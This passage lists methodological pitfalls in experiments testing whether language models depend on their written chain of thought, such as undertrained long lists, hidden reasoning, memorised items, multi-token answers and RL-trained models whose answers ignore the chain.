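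- Too little training on long lists. With 256 items, 16,000 updates were not enough for He and colleagues' models to reach full accuracy even on the clock, so they left this length out of their main comparison. Without the clock as a control, it would have been easy to read the same failure on permutations as a depth limit.

- Hidden reasoning. A model may reason before its visible answer even when the prompt asks for an immediate one. Brauer and colleagues gave Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, an empty block in place of its reasoning, and He and colleagues blocked the token that would have reopened it. With a commercial model, users often can't verify that it wrote nothing else.

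- Contaminated items. Answers that a model remembers from training make the gain from written steps look too small. Random lists of eight symbols avoid this, since there are about 168 trillion of them, but a model can easily memorise all 3,600 pairs. Holding out some symbols is a stricter test. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) divides the elements of these groups into classes, for example by type of permutation. The chosen class must still be able to produce all 60 results. On the clock, even hours alone never add up to an odd one.

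- Long direct answers. A limit of 32 tokens lets a four-layer network use a path of 128 layers before it writes the last token, which is enough for a short chain of thought. The answer should be a single token, or researchers should score only the first one. He and colleagues allowed 24 tokens on the tasks they described in words, because an answer such as "Upright-North" takes several tokens.

- Edits that never reach the answer. On 3 of the 22 model versions that He and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning, accuracy was the same whether they kept, shuffled or removed the chain. The answers they forced from these models ignored the chain altogether. One of the three scored 32.5% in every condition, so its results could pass for evidence that it didn't need its written steps.
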